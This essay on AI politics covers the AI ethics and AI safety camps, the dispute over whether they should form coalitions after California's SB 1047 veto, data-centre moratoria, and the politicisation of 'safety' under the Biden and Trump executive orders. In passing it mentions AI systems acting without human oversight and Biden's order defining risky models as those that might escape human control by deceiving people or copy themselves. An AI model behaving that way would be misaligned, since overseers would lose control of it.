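In an autumn 2025 interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argued that doom is a kind of hype, because claiming that a system is so powerful it will kill us all "is a way of saying it's very powerful". On her account, people who expect AI to solve every problem and people who expect it to end humanity agree that it is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. Her book with Hanna, *The AI Con*, as quoted by Religion News Service, says that nearly all "doomers" think developing AI is "a net good" and that many have spent their working lives on it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* likewise observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it.

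The AI Now Institute focuses more on the effects of warnings about AI than on the motives behind them. It argues that even a sincere warning can make people think AI is more powerful than it is, which encourages investors and customers. A warning can also persuade a government that it is in an arms race, and the institute sees this logic in America's increasingly aggressive export controls. And it can narrow the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. A nurse who knows that a particular system doesn't belong on a ward is then left out, because only people who understand the models count as experts.

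The argument doesn't explain the motives of campaigners outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which leading AI companies have announced as their goal, so its campaign is hard to explain as advertising. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the initiative, and more than 134,000 people have signed its statement. Safety groups also fought much of the industry over SB 1047. As an example of how the alarm comes from inside the industry, Hanna told KQED that *AI 2027*'s lead author works at OpenAI, but that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from the company in 2024.

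None of this answers the AI Now Institute's point about effects, because investors can draw their own conclusions from a warning. But the institute does not measure how large the effect is. Showing that safety campaigners enrich the companies would require separating the influence of their warnings from that of executives who promise enormous profits. Export controls also have ordinary military and commercial motives. For now, the institute's claim is a plausible conjecture about publicity. It bears mainly on how a coalition should talk, and a coalition can campaign for audits or liability without describing any product as godlike.

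Gebru and colleagues also objected that the pause letter's language shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They wrote that it credits software with agency, when the people accountable are its builders. Maréchal makes the same point using nuclear weapons, to which safety advocates often compare AI. She said that nobody discussing nuclear weapons treats the bombs as agents, and everyone understands that people decide how many to build and whether to use them. On the same podcast, Hanna criticised David Krueger, an AI researcher on Sanders' panel, who had warned of systems that could act for long periods without human oversight. Hanna wanted to hear about the officials and managers who connect such systems to something critical.

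Bender conceded that Krueger sounded as if he were placing some responsibility on the companies. He had said that they were designing their systems to be autonomous, which is an accusation because the law does not usually excuse people when a dangerous thing in their keeping acts by itself. The owner of an escaped tiger, for example, is responsible for the harm it does. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for liability in the letter that Gebru and colleagues criticised. Their complaint is stronger against a company that says nobody can predict what its models will do, because a defendant in a negligence case may escape liability if it could not have foreseen the harm. Mysterious talk about digital minds could help with that defence, but it would help much less if the company itself had warned the public about the danger.

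### Whose money

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the pause letter asserted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk had private reasons for wanting OpenAI to stop, whatever he believed about extinction. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and he started a rival company, xAI, in the year of the letter.

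Müller and Spielkamp are more concerned with influence on government. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed $336 million to safety research, and in 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of the four senators leading the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp also think that longtermist concerns suit the companies financially. If superintelligence never escapes control, the companies keep their profits, and if it does, no one will survive to be affected by the loss. A company can therefore look responsible by funding research on that danger, while avoiding accountability for harms that might cost it money this year.

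Maréchal (2026) writes in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* that effective altruists "flood the tech policy domain with cash" and finance think tanks and advocacy organisations. She also cites reports that the 2026 primary elections were turning into a proxy war between effective altruists and accelerationists allied with Donald Trump. If so, effective altruists are spending at least some of their money to oppose a powerful part of the industry.

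The fellowship shows that safety donors had access to the Senate, but not that they got what they wanted. By Bender and Hanna's count, one of the nine forums was entirely about doom. Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute is a reason to view its proposals with some suspicion, but its later call for a ban on superintelligence, which would also bind xAI, is a reason to be a little less suspicious. The ethics camp has ties to technology money too. DAIR began with help from the Kapor Center, whose co-founder Mitch Kapor made his fortune in software. Mitchell was working for the AI company Hugging Face when she criticised the letter, and few people would dismiss her arguments for that reason.

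The imbalance of resources is harder to answer. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers see the safety camp as better at organising, recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some in AI safety dispute this. But if one partner in a coalition pays for the staff, polling and advertisements, it will tend to decide which clause the lobbyists defend in the final negotiations, even if everyone acts in good faith. An ethics organisation would have good reason to ask for control of a share of the budget, or a veto over the platform, before it joined.

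### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the beliefs behind much safety work. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a set of overlapping movements while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the website Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates the coinage to 2023 and spells out the letters:

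- Transhumanism is the project of improving the human body and mind through technology.
- Extropianism, an early form of it, added the hope of ever longer lives and unlimited growth.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that machines will overtake human intelligence, together with the wish to bring this about.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space.
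- Rationalism here means an online community, much of it inspired by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among the people building AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers evade accountability. Torres has also written that effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

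Safety researchers reply, as Bristow and colleagues report, that the acronym conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever the people who first proposed it believed. A warning about a reactor can be true even if its author holds ugly views. The pause letter also doesn't fit the genealogy well. Its drafters listed human cloning, changes to the human germline and eugenics as good examples of technologies that society had "hit pause" on. Gebru and colleagues protested that the list treated eugenics as only potentially catastrophic, when it has already done real harm. Even so, an organisation that wanted to create enhanced posthumans would be unlikely to have chosen those examples.

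Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermism's arithmetic, and their objection doesn't depend on where the idea came from. Suppose that 10^58 people could live in the future, a figure that Bender mocks on her podcast, and that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one part in 10^20. The expected gain is 10^38 lives, far more than the 8 × 10^9 or so people alive today. By this reckoning, no injustice to living people could outweigh the project, however shaky the estimate of its effect. Müller and Spielkamp add that the probabilities are experts' guesses about something unprecedented, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss. They also think that dignity and basic rights don't belong in such a calculation.

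Most safety campaigners can make their case without the 10^58 possible future lives. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, and people can find that alarming without caring about distant descendants. But the argument then depends on the 1%, and a critic who puts the probability near zero will be no more persuaded than before. Some critics object separately to weighing rights against expected deaths, and their objection also applies to the 80 million figure whenever someone uses it to argue that discrimination can wait.

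For a coalition, Torres's comparison with the accelerationists may matter more than the history of eugenics. The Future of Life Institute wants to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that developers should instead build well-scoped systems with a defined purpose. The institute and its critics could therefore oppose the same project for years. They would split over it only if someone showed how to build superintelligence safely, and current evidence doesn't suggest that will happen soon.

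### Why Bender rejects the word "schism"

Bender objects to the word "schism" on historical grounds in a July 2023 Medium post, *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (cited in Bjarnason 2023). A schism divides a group that was once united, and she denies that AI ethics and AI safety ever were. Bristow and colleagues broadly support her. They trace the safety camp's intellectual roots to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, far from the disciplines behind AI ethics, and find that in many cases the two communities had never had much contact.

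The word matters because it changes what a refusal means. If the camps had once been united, a scholar who declined to reconcile would look petty, but if they have always been separate, she is turning down a new proposal, and the people making it have to explain what they offer. The pause letter's footnote shows how easily this history can be overlooked, since it cites two incompatible lines of research as if they supported one conclusion.

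Bender makes a good case against speaking of reunion, but it leaves open whether the camps should now form an alliance. Many alliances join groups with no common past. Randi Weingarten's teachers' union and the Future of Life Institute had no shared history before they worked on the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bender's account also describes the past better than the present, since many researchers now use the vocabulary of both fields.

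### Terms on which some critics would cooperate

Müller and Spielkamp come closest to stating conditions for a coalition. They accept that future people matter, and they are open to borrowing forecasting and quantitative methods. But they think genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermists use calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs every present harm. An ally would have to accept that large numbers can't override rights, and let affected people take part in decisions. They also offer longtermists a reason to care about present harms. Human rights violations can erode democracy, a weak democracy may fail to cooperate with other states, and nobody can deal with an existential threat without cooperation. They admit that showing how far longtermists neglect such chains of events would take empirical research.

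Gebru and colleagues set no terms for an alliance, but their reply to the pause letter suggests they could support a text that held developers responsible, required disclosure and protected workers, provided it didn't present AI as a mind. In a 2023 statement, the executive committee of FAccT and more than 250 members of its community asked for policy based on years of existing research into AI's harms. The statement covers systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which would include frontier models.

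Some critics already work alongside safety advocates, in single-issue alliances or looser arrangements. Mitchell testified at a Senate hearing in September 2024 with William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that the witnesses agreed on the central complaint that companies reward speed and neglect safety. In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) recommended transparency, better measurement of data and models, and a duty to consider foreseeable harms before release. She did not have to share anyone's estimate of extinction risk to recommend these. The AI Now Institute has published a report on the national-security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks, and in May 2025 its co-director Amba Kak testified against a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws, which safety groups also opposed.

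Maréchal's condition would be harder for safety groups to meet. She thinks technology policy has become part of a struggle between democracy and fascism, and that judging proposals apart from that struggle is "appeasement at best". At Sanders' panel, Tegmark spoke proudly of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", and Hanna responded with "endless screaming". Weingarten counted the conservatives in the Pro-Human campaign as an advantage. Maréchal would presumably reject an alliance that included Steve Bannon even if it adopted every demand AI ethics advocates have made.

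## The fear that catastrophic risk would be diluted

Some AI safety advocates don't want an alliance either, because they expect that a movement with many demands would give up theirs first or win laws that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. This objection has little to do with whether the ethics camp is right. The fear of dilution became a public argument in the days after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's frontier-model bill, on 29 September 2024.

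### The argument after the veto

After a narrow bill failed, Rob Wiblin asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". The new bill would include SB 1047 and add rules to satisfy unions, actors, AI ethics advocates and people concerned about disinformation. Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has close ties to effective altruism, did not answer the question himself.

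Dean Ball responded in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 (*What Comes After SB 1047?*). Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, podcast). He had opposed the bill and thought Newsom was wise to veto it, because it tried to do too much at once. But he was friendly to the safety movement, which he called "a long-term friend of anyone who wants to see positive technological transformation".

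Ball warned the AI safety movement against an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders", which he thought would turn it into one more left-wing cause. More than a hundred members of the actors' union had supported SB 1047, and Ball said some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. In his view they would like anything that "hurts AI". He also disliked the laws such allies would ask for, which would make businesses document and assess each important use of AI, much as Colorado's original AI Act would have done. He admitted a popular front "could even work", but he preferred to split SB 1047 into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and look for agreement on any one of them.

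Ball wanted AI to advance quickly, so he had his own reasons for hoping that the safety movement would stay small and fond of technology. A safety advocate who cares only about preventing a catastrophe need not share those reasons. His remark about the actors is more troubling for such an advocate, because an ally who will support any measure against AI is useful when a good bill comes up but will be just as pleased with a useless one.

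Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the safety camp, replied to Ball on Astral Codex Ten that "coalition politics doesn't require perfect agreement". He gave the example of the United States and its European allies, which worked with some unsavoury socialists to defeat the Nazis and remained capitalist democracies afterwards. He concluded that safety advocates should find out what deals they could get from Ball's side and from the socialists, and take the better one.

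Alexander did not expect much from Ball's side. Supporters of SB 1047 had already weakened it considerably, he wrote, and the big technology companies had ignored the concessions and told everyone the bill would destroy California. He said he was starting to respect the socialist slogan "That already was the compromise". He thought it was up to Ball to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker version.

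The other deal looked better to Alexander than it would have a year earlier, when he assumed the left would never accept safety advocates as partners. Socialist magazines had covered SB 1047 fairly. Nathan Robinson, who edits one of them, Current Affairs, wrote that he had thought most claims about AI were hype until he used it. Alexander also thought the fight over the bill had shown socialists that safety advocates would stand up to at least some Silicon Valley billionaires. He hoped socialists would now treat people like him as "allies of convenience".

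He was right that allies can have different reasons and even dislike each other. But his wartime example leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a legislature can give a union what it wants and leave a safety group with nothing. The Allies could only win the war together. SB 1047 is a better example for his argument. One of its three co-sponsors, Economic Security Project Action, was a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics. Alexander reports that someone made a deal and the cluster went into the bill. Nobody in the exchange suggested that this had weakened the safety rules, so adding an ally's demand doesn't have to weaken them.

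As for Ball's compromise, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. This is some evidence that a weaker bill could satisfy people who were dissatisfied with SB 1047.

### How a safety demand gets lost

The simplest worry is that a coalition would take up safety advocates' time. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. With so few advocates, every week that one of them spends on a partner's copyright bill is a noticeable loss. But there is a net loss only if safety groups give their partners more help than they receive.

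Legislators' attention may be harder to get after they have passed one AI bill. Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but is best known for rebutting exaggerated claims about its environmental effects, made this argument in 2026. He suspects that many voters just want politicians to do something about AI. A politician who has passed one popular measure has met that demand and received the credit, so colleagues may think a second bill, with rules for frontier models, is unnecessary. Masley says he is unsure about this and that the public might get both bills.

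Bargaining could do more damage. Suppose a bill contains frontier-model audits, protection for workers and a limit on electricity prices, and its sponsor has to drop one to win the last few votes. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Anton Leicht as saying that environmental and labour groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks". He concludes that such trade-offs will go against safety advocates. Civil society does seem to give the subject little weight. Campaign groups and others sent 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that fewer than 1% of them explicitly mentioned existential risk and only one used the word "takeover".

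The outcome also depends on what the coalition's opponents most want removed, not only on the size of each lobby. If the AI companies object less to an audit than to a rule against replacing workers, they may offer to accept the audit if the coalition drops the rule, in which case the union loses what it wanted.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues that a mass movement for AI safety would gradually become "an everything bagel of populist commitments". Leicht thinks complicated arguments about loss of control will never attract a mass following, so organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and on hostility to technology companies. These causes would then take over because they are easier to explain and campaign on.

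He gives two reasons why AI safety is unusually exposed to this. One is that its demands have to keep changing. A campaign for a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, say 10^25 operations, would be unworkable by now because developers have found other ways to improve their models. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed.

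The other reason is that nobody can see whether the risk is falling. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, and if the number stops falling after a seatbelt law, they can turn to car design or speed limits and their supporters will understand why. There is no such count for human extinction. Leicht adds that some apparent victories may be harmful, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them.

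Politicians can easily satisfy a movement in this position with the wrong law. Leicht points out that many AI policies are a good answer to "people want AI regulation" but do little for safety. The looser the connection between what the crowd wants and what the experts ask for, the less reason a politician has to choose the experts' version. Ball saw the same difficulty in the actors' support, and it can arise without any of the allies acting in bad faith.

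### Credibility

Safety advocates ask people to believe something strange, so they have more to lose than most campaigners if they are caught repeating a falsehood. Masley's example is the widespread belief that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, was also thinking of data centres' water use when he spoke to Transformer in 2025 for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He feared that AI safety would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation if it allied with broader anti-AI groups.

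Masley thinks such claims also make it harder to explain the danger. People who think AI is a wasteful toy tend to avoid using it, so they don't see how quickly it is improving. And if they believe today's chatbots are useless, it is hard for them to believe that future systems could escape human control.

A coalition can avoid this cost by telling the truth. Masley knows of no safety group that spreads the false statistics, and he wants advocates to talk to people who oppose data centres, as long as the advocates say what they believe. Telling the truth may annoy some allies, but unlike the final bargaining over a bill, it is within the safety groups' control.

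*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, extends the worry to true claims. Its example is an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and who keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will begin to wonder how real the asteroid is. The comparison works well for the essay's subject, safety researchers who comment on the Middle East or campus culture, but it is less convincing as an argument against a coalition with AI ethics. Someone who warns that companies release AI systems without adequate testing does not look distracted when she mentions that some of those systems discriminate against job applicants.

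### The campaigns against data centres

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, illustrates the fear of dilution. It would ban the building of new data centres across the United States until Congress passed several other laws, which Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge lists in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. These laws would require the government to review AI products before release, prevent job losses and protect households from higher electricity prices. They would also give communities a veto over data centres, deny the centres subsidies and require that union members build them.

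Purser called this a "progressive policy grab bag" and argued that tying so many problems to one solution makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She also noted that Sanders's written statement began with the environment and electricity prices, moved on to jobs, and came to AI safety last. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, observed that Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez, his co-sponsor, used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity bills. Hashim concluded that safety was "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, and wondered what would remain of it once Sanders handed over the leadership of the populist left.

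This is stronger evidence about emphasis than about bargaining, because the bill had almost no chance of passing and nobody had to trade anything away. The bill also included a serious safety demand, government review before release, although its sponsors did not define "safe". A better test would be which conditions survived if a version with a real chance of passing had to lose half of them.

The ban itself may not make anyone safer. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, that a one-year ban on new data centres in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, assuming companies build none of the blocked centres elsewhere. Masley adds that developers train frontier models at perhaps a dozen large sites, and he knew of no local campaign that had stopped one of them. Most of the blocked centres would have run finished models for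 customers. A ban would therefore make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most capable models kept improving.

A national ban would have a larger effect. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post by a safety advocate who favours an international treaty against superintelligence, estimates that a year-long freeze might delay frontier models by some months. Companies would meanwhile do more research with the computers they already had. The post suggests the best outcome would be for the bill to make a pause respectable and then fail.

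Masley says he would be proved wrong if the local campaigns led to a national moratorium with strict export controls. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed something close to that. So he and the campaigns' supporters disagree largely about whether stopping a data centre in one county is a step towards a national law. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* gives a reason to doubt that it is, since people who have kept a data centre out of their own neighbourhood may lose interest in the larger question. Masley also points to a poll by the news site Heatmap in which opponents of data centres explained their views in their own words, and very few mentioned anything like a worry about AI safety.

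The campaigns have nonetheless grown far beyond anything the safety movement has organised. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states. It reports that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones," it says. But a stalled project may move to the next county, so these sums don't refute Narayanan's estimate.

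By July, Governor Kathy Hochul had announced a data-centre moratorium in New York. Weigel (2026), in *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*, took this as a sign that the backlash was nearing the Democratic mainstream. New York already had a frontier-model law, so its moratorium cannot show whether one popular measure leaves a legislature unwilling to pass more AI rules. A state that passed a moratorium before a frontier-model law would be a better test.

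### Whether there is much to dilute

Some safety advocates accept all this and still want to join. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, another 2026 post, would accept "bits and pieces" of a data-centre moratorium in return for a stake in the anti-AI bloc, though it does not defend the moratorium as good policy. That trade makes sense if the bloc later supports rules on frontier AI.

Others doubt that safety advocates would lose much by joining a broad coalition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about existential risk will not build the movement that good policy needs. Hashim, despite his worries about the junior partner, thinks that riding the populist wave "may be the only way" for existential risk to get a hearing. On this view, a campaign focused only on safety would lose, so it is a mistake to judge a broad coalition against a safety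 campaign that wins.

That claim goes too far for California, where both chambers passed SB 1047 and only the governor's veto stopped it. It is more persuasive about Congress, which had passed nothing comparable.

There are also ways to cooperate that limit the danger. PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposals. The demand therefore stays fixed even when members' reasons differ. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement holds together in a similar way, because its quarrelling factions all want to limit warming. She wasn't sure that the AI safety and ethics groups could agree on any single goal. A fixed demand also brings back Leicht's problem of what to do when it goes out of date.

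Leicht would prefer a variety of small organisations, each speaking for one constituency about one issue, such as artists about copyright or workers about their jobs. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with a campaign for laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups could support each other campaign by campaign, and none could take over the others. So the best-developed version of the dilution argument applies to a mass movement with a shared platform and is compatible with single-issue alliances.

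### A worked example

The invented numbers below illustrate Alexander's advice to compare the two deals. They do not estimate any real bill's chances.

Suppose that a narrow frontier-model bill has a 30% chance of becoming law, and count the good it would do against catastrophic risk as 1. A broad bill has more supporters and a 60% chance, but by the time it passes it keeps only 40% of that value. The expected values are

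narrow bill: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

broad bill: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The narrow bill is better, although it is half as likely to pass. In general, if the chances are *p*<sub>narrow</sub> and *p*<sub>broad</sub> and the broad bill keeps a share *v* of the value, the broad bill is better when

*v* > *p*<sub>narrow</sub> / *p*<sub>broad</sub>.

Doubling the bill's chance of passing from 30% to 60% is worth it only if the bill keeps more than half of its value (0.30 / 0.60). If it keeps 40%, its chance of passing would have to exceed 75%.

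The gap between 0.30 and 0.24 is small, and several factors the model omits could reverse it. For example, narrow bills lose content too, as Alexander's complaint about the concessions on SB 1047 shows. If the narrow bill loses a fifth of its value before it passes, it is worth 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, and the two bills are equal.

The model also leaves out the harm a defeat can do. Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that policymakers elsewhere might see little reason to accept a safety bill if California, which understands AI and likes regulation, would not. If each defeat does an amount of harm *c*, the narrow bill, which fails 70% of the time, has a value of 0.30 − 0.70*c*, and the broad one, which fails 40% of the time, has a value of 0.24 − 0.40*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 0.20, and the broad bill is better when *c* is higher.

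A second attempt can favour the narrow bill. Suppose that after any defeat, campaigners try again the next year with the narrow bill and the same 30% chance, and that defeat does no other harm. Starting narrow is then worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51. Starting broad is worth 0.24 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.36 if a weak law ends the legislature's interest in the subject, as Masley fears. But a weak law might also help the coalition pass a stronger one later. If the coalition has a chance *a* of coming back to win the missing 60% of the value, starting broad is worth 0.36 + 0.36*a*, which exceeds 0.51 when *a* is above about 42%. For someone who expects dangerous systems within a year or two and so cannot count on a second attempt, the first calculation applies.

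All these figures give the allies' own provisions a value of zero, which few people would accept. If a safety advocate thinks the protections for workers and against discrimination are worth more than 0.10 on the same scale, the broad bill is worth more even in the original example. Ball, who thinks rules on individual uses of AI do harm, would give these protections a negative value.

Finally, the 60% chance is an assumption that favours the broad bill. Each added clause can bring opponents as well as supporters, and Purser expects bundling to make success less likely. If the broad bill had the same 30% chance as the narrow one, it would be worth only 0.12.

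## The fear of losing allies on the right

A broad platform can also lose a bill votes, and the safety advocates who worry about this are mostly thinking of Republican votes. A bill needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress to become law, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to reach the president. So while Donald Trump is president, a bill that only Democrats support has little chance of becoming law. These advocates think catastrophic risk isn't yet associated with either party. They fear a joint platform with civil-rights groups and opponents of disinformation would make Republicans see the whole subject as a Democratic one.

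*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* warns that people are already starting to see AI safety as left-wing. Both sides have noticed that regulating technology companies sounds like a left-wing cause and beating China like a right-wing one. The essay recommends that safety organisations act like nonpartisan think tanks, with no official opinions on other subjects and no endorsements except perhaps over AI safety. A shared platform with a civil-rights group would break that rule. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* proposes annual briefings for politicians of both parties and a law requiring companies to report safety incidents, on the theory that clear evidence is harder to spin. *The current AI strategic landscape* is more pessimistic, predicting that a split between left and right is almost inevitable and would mean "a lot of trouble".

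The argument is stronger in Washington than in California because civil-rights allies help most where the missing votes are Democratic. Suppose 52 senators already support a frontier-model bill and its sponsors need eight more. If nearly all the remaining senators are Republicans, a clause against algorithmic discrimination will win over few of them and may put off several. The same clause might help in California, where Democrats hold large majorities and the last person to persuade is a Democratic governor.

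Some people in AI safety are less afraid of partisanship. They point out that one party acting alone has often achieved major policy changes, and that a committed party can also do a good deal through government agencies. But its opponents can later undo policies they never supported, as happened to the most ambitious federal AI policy of the Biden years.

### An order for both camps

Joe Biden signed that policy, *Executive Order 14110*, on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section dealt with the safety camp's concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until officials set a better threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order's definition of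 these models included those that might help non-experts make biological weapons or might escape human control by deceiving people.

The seventh section of Biden's executive order on AI, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", dealt with the ethics camp's concerns. Biden told the attorney general to support enforcement of civil-rights law against discrimination by AI. He also asked for guidance on the software federal contractors use in hiring and on programs that screen tenants. Other parts of the order covered workers, patients and students. The order therefore resembled an omnibus bill, but Biden could issue it without any Republican votes.

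The reporting duty in Biden's order did not depend on its civil-rights section, but the order's definition of red-teaming connected the two subjects. It described red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", and companies would have to report the results of red-teaming based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A suspicious reader could infer that the government would grade chatbots on their opinions. Until NIST wrote that guidance, however, the tests that companies had to report concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence real or virtual events, and models that might copy themselves.

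Vice President Kamala Harris linked the subjects more closely. Around the first global summit on AI safety, in November 2023, she said the risks of AI included threats both to humanity as a whole and to the most vulnerable communities, and she spoke of disinformation when discussing existential threats. Advocates of a single coalition would like more politicians to talk this way, but Republicans later quoted her words as evidence.

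Some safety advocates now think it was careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. They wish a few Republicans had publicly endorsed the proposals first. Others reply that Congress seemed unlikely to do anything significant, which made an order attractive to anyone who thought time was short.

### How "safety" became "woke"

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked both camps' concerns in a single speech in summer 2024. The committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* records him mocking the idea that a new bureaucracy could protect people from false or biased output, a warmer climate and even "the entire annihilation of the human race". He said that rich AI entrepreneurs were exaggerating the danger so that the government would protect them from competition. Bender similarly calls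 doom a kind of hype, but she wants more regulation of the companies, while Cruz wanted less.

In September he wrote to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had helped draft the section on security testing. In the letter, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), he called NIST's rules "woke AI 'safety' standards" and described that section as a plan to control speech. He pointed out that RAND's president sat on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risk and related subjects. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. He also cited RAND's government contracts for research on misinformation, and argued that the people who shaped the AI rules had already helped censor social media.

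Cruz's argument had some basis. A RAND paper had suggested that the government consider requirements for content moderation by AI platforms. But RAND studies many subjects, and a paper on misinformation by some of its staff is very weak evidence of why others wanted tests for biological weapons.

Other conservatives took up the same theme. In March 2025 ADF (2025), a Christian legal organisation, requested the federal AI Safety Institute's correspondence with outside partners that contained terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". The institute was the part of NIST that tested advanced models. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025), from a conservative media watchdog, put Biden's order on a list of 57 "censorship initiatives". In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had already named both camps' concerns as enemies of progress.

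### What Trump removed and what he kept

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It told officials to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind only what conflicted with the new policy.

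At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). The administration was then planning to dismiss many of the AI Safety Institute's staff. In March, NIST sent the institute's partners a new agreement. It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to Smith's *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025). Officials had evidently come to group the term "safety" with the ethics camp's terms.

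In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). But he told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, which safety researchers had already wanted the institute to study. FedScoop judged that its main role was largely unchanged. The institute had also brought together a group of agencies to test models for national-security risks, and that group was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. MRC Free Speech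 America was disappointed, because it had wanted the administration to dismantle the institute.

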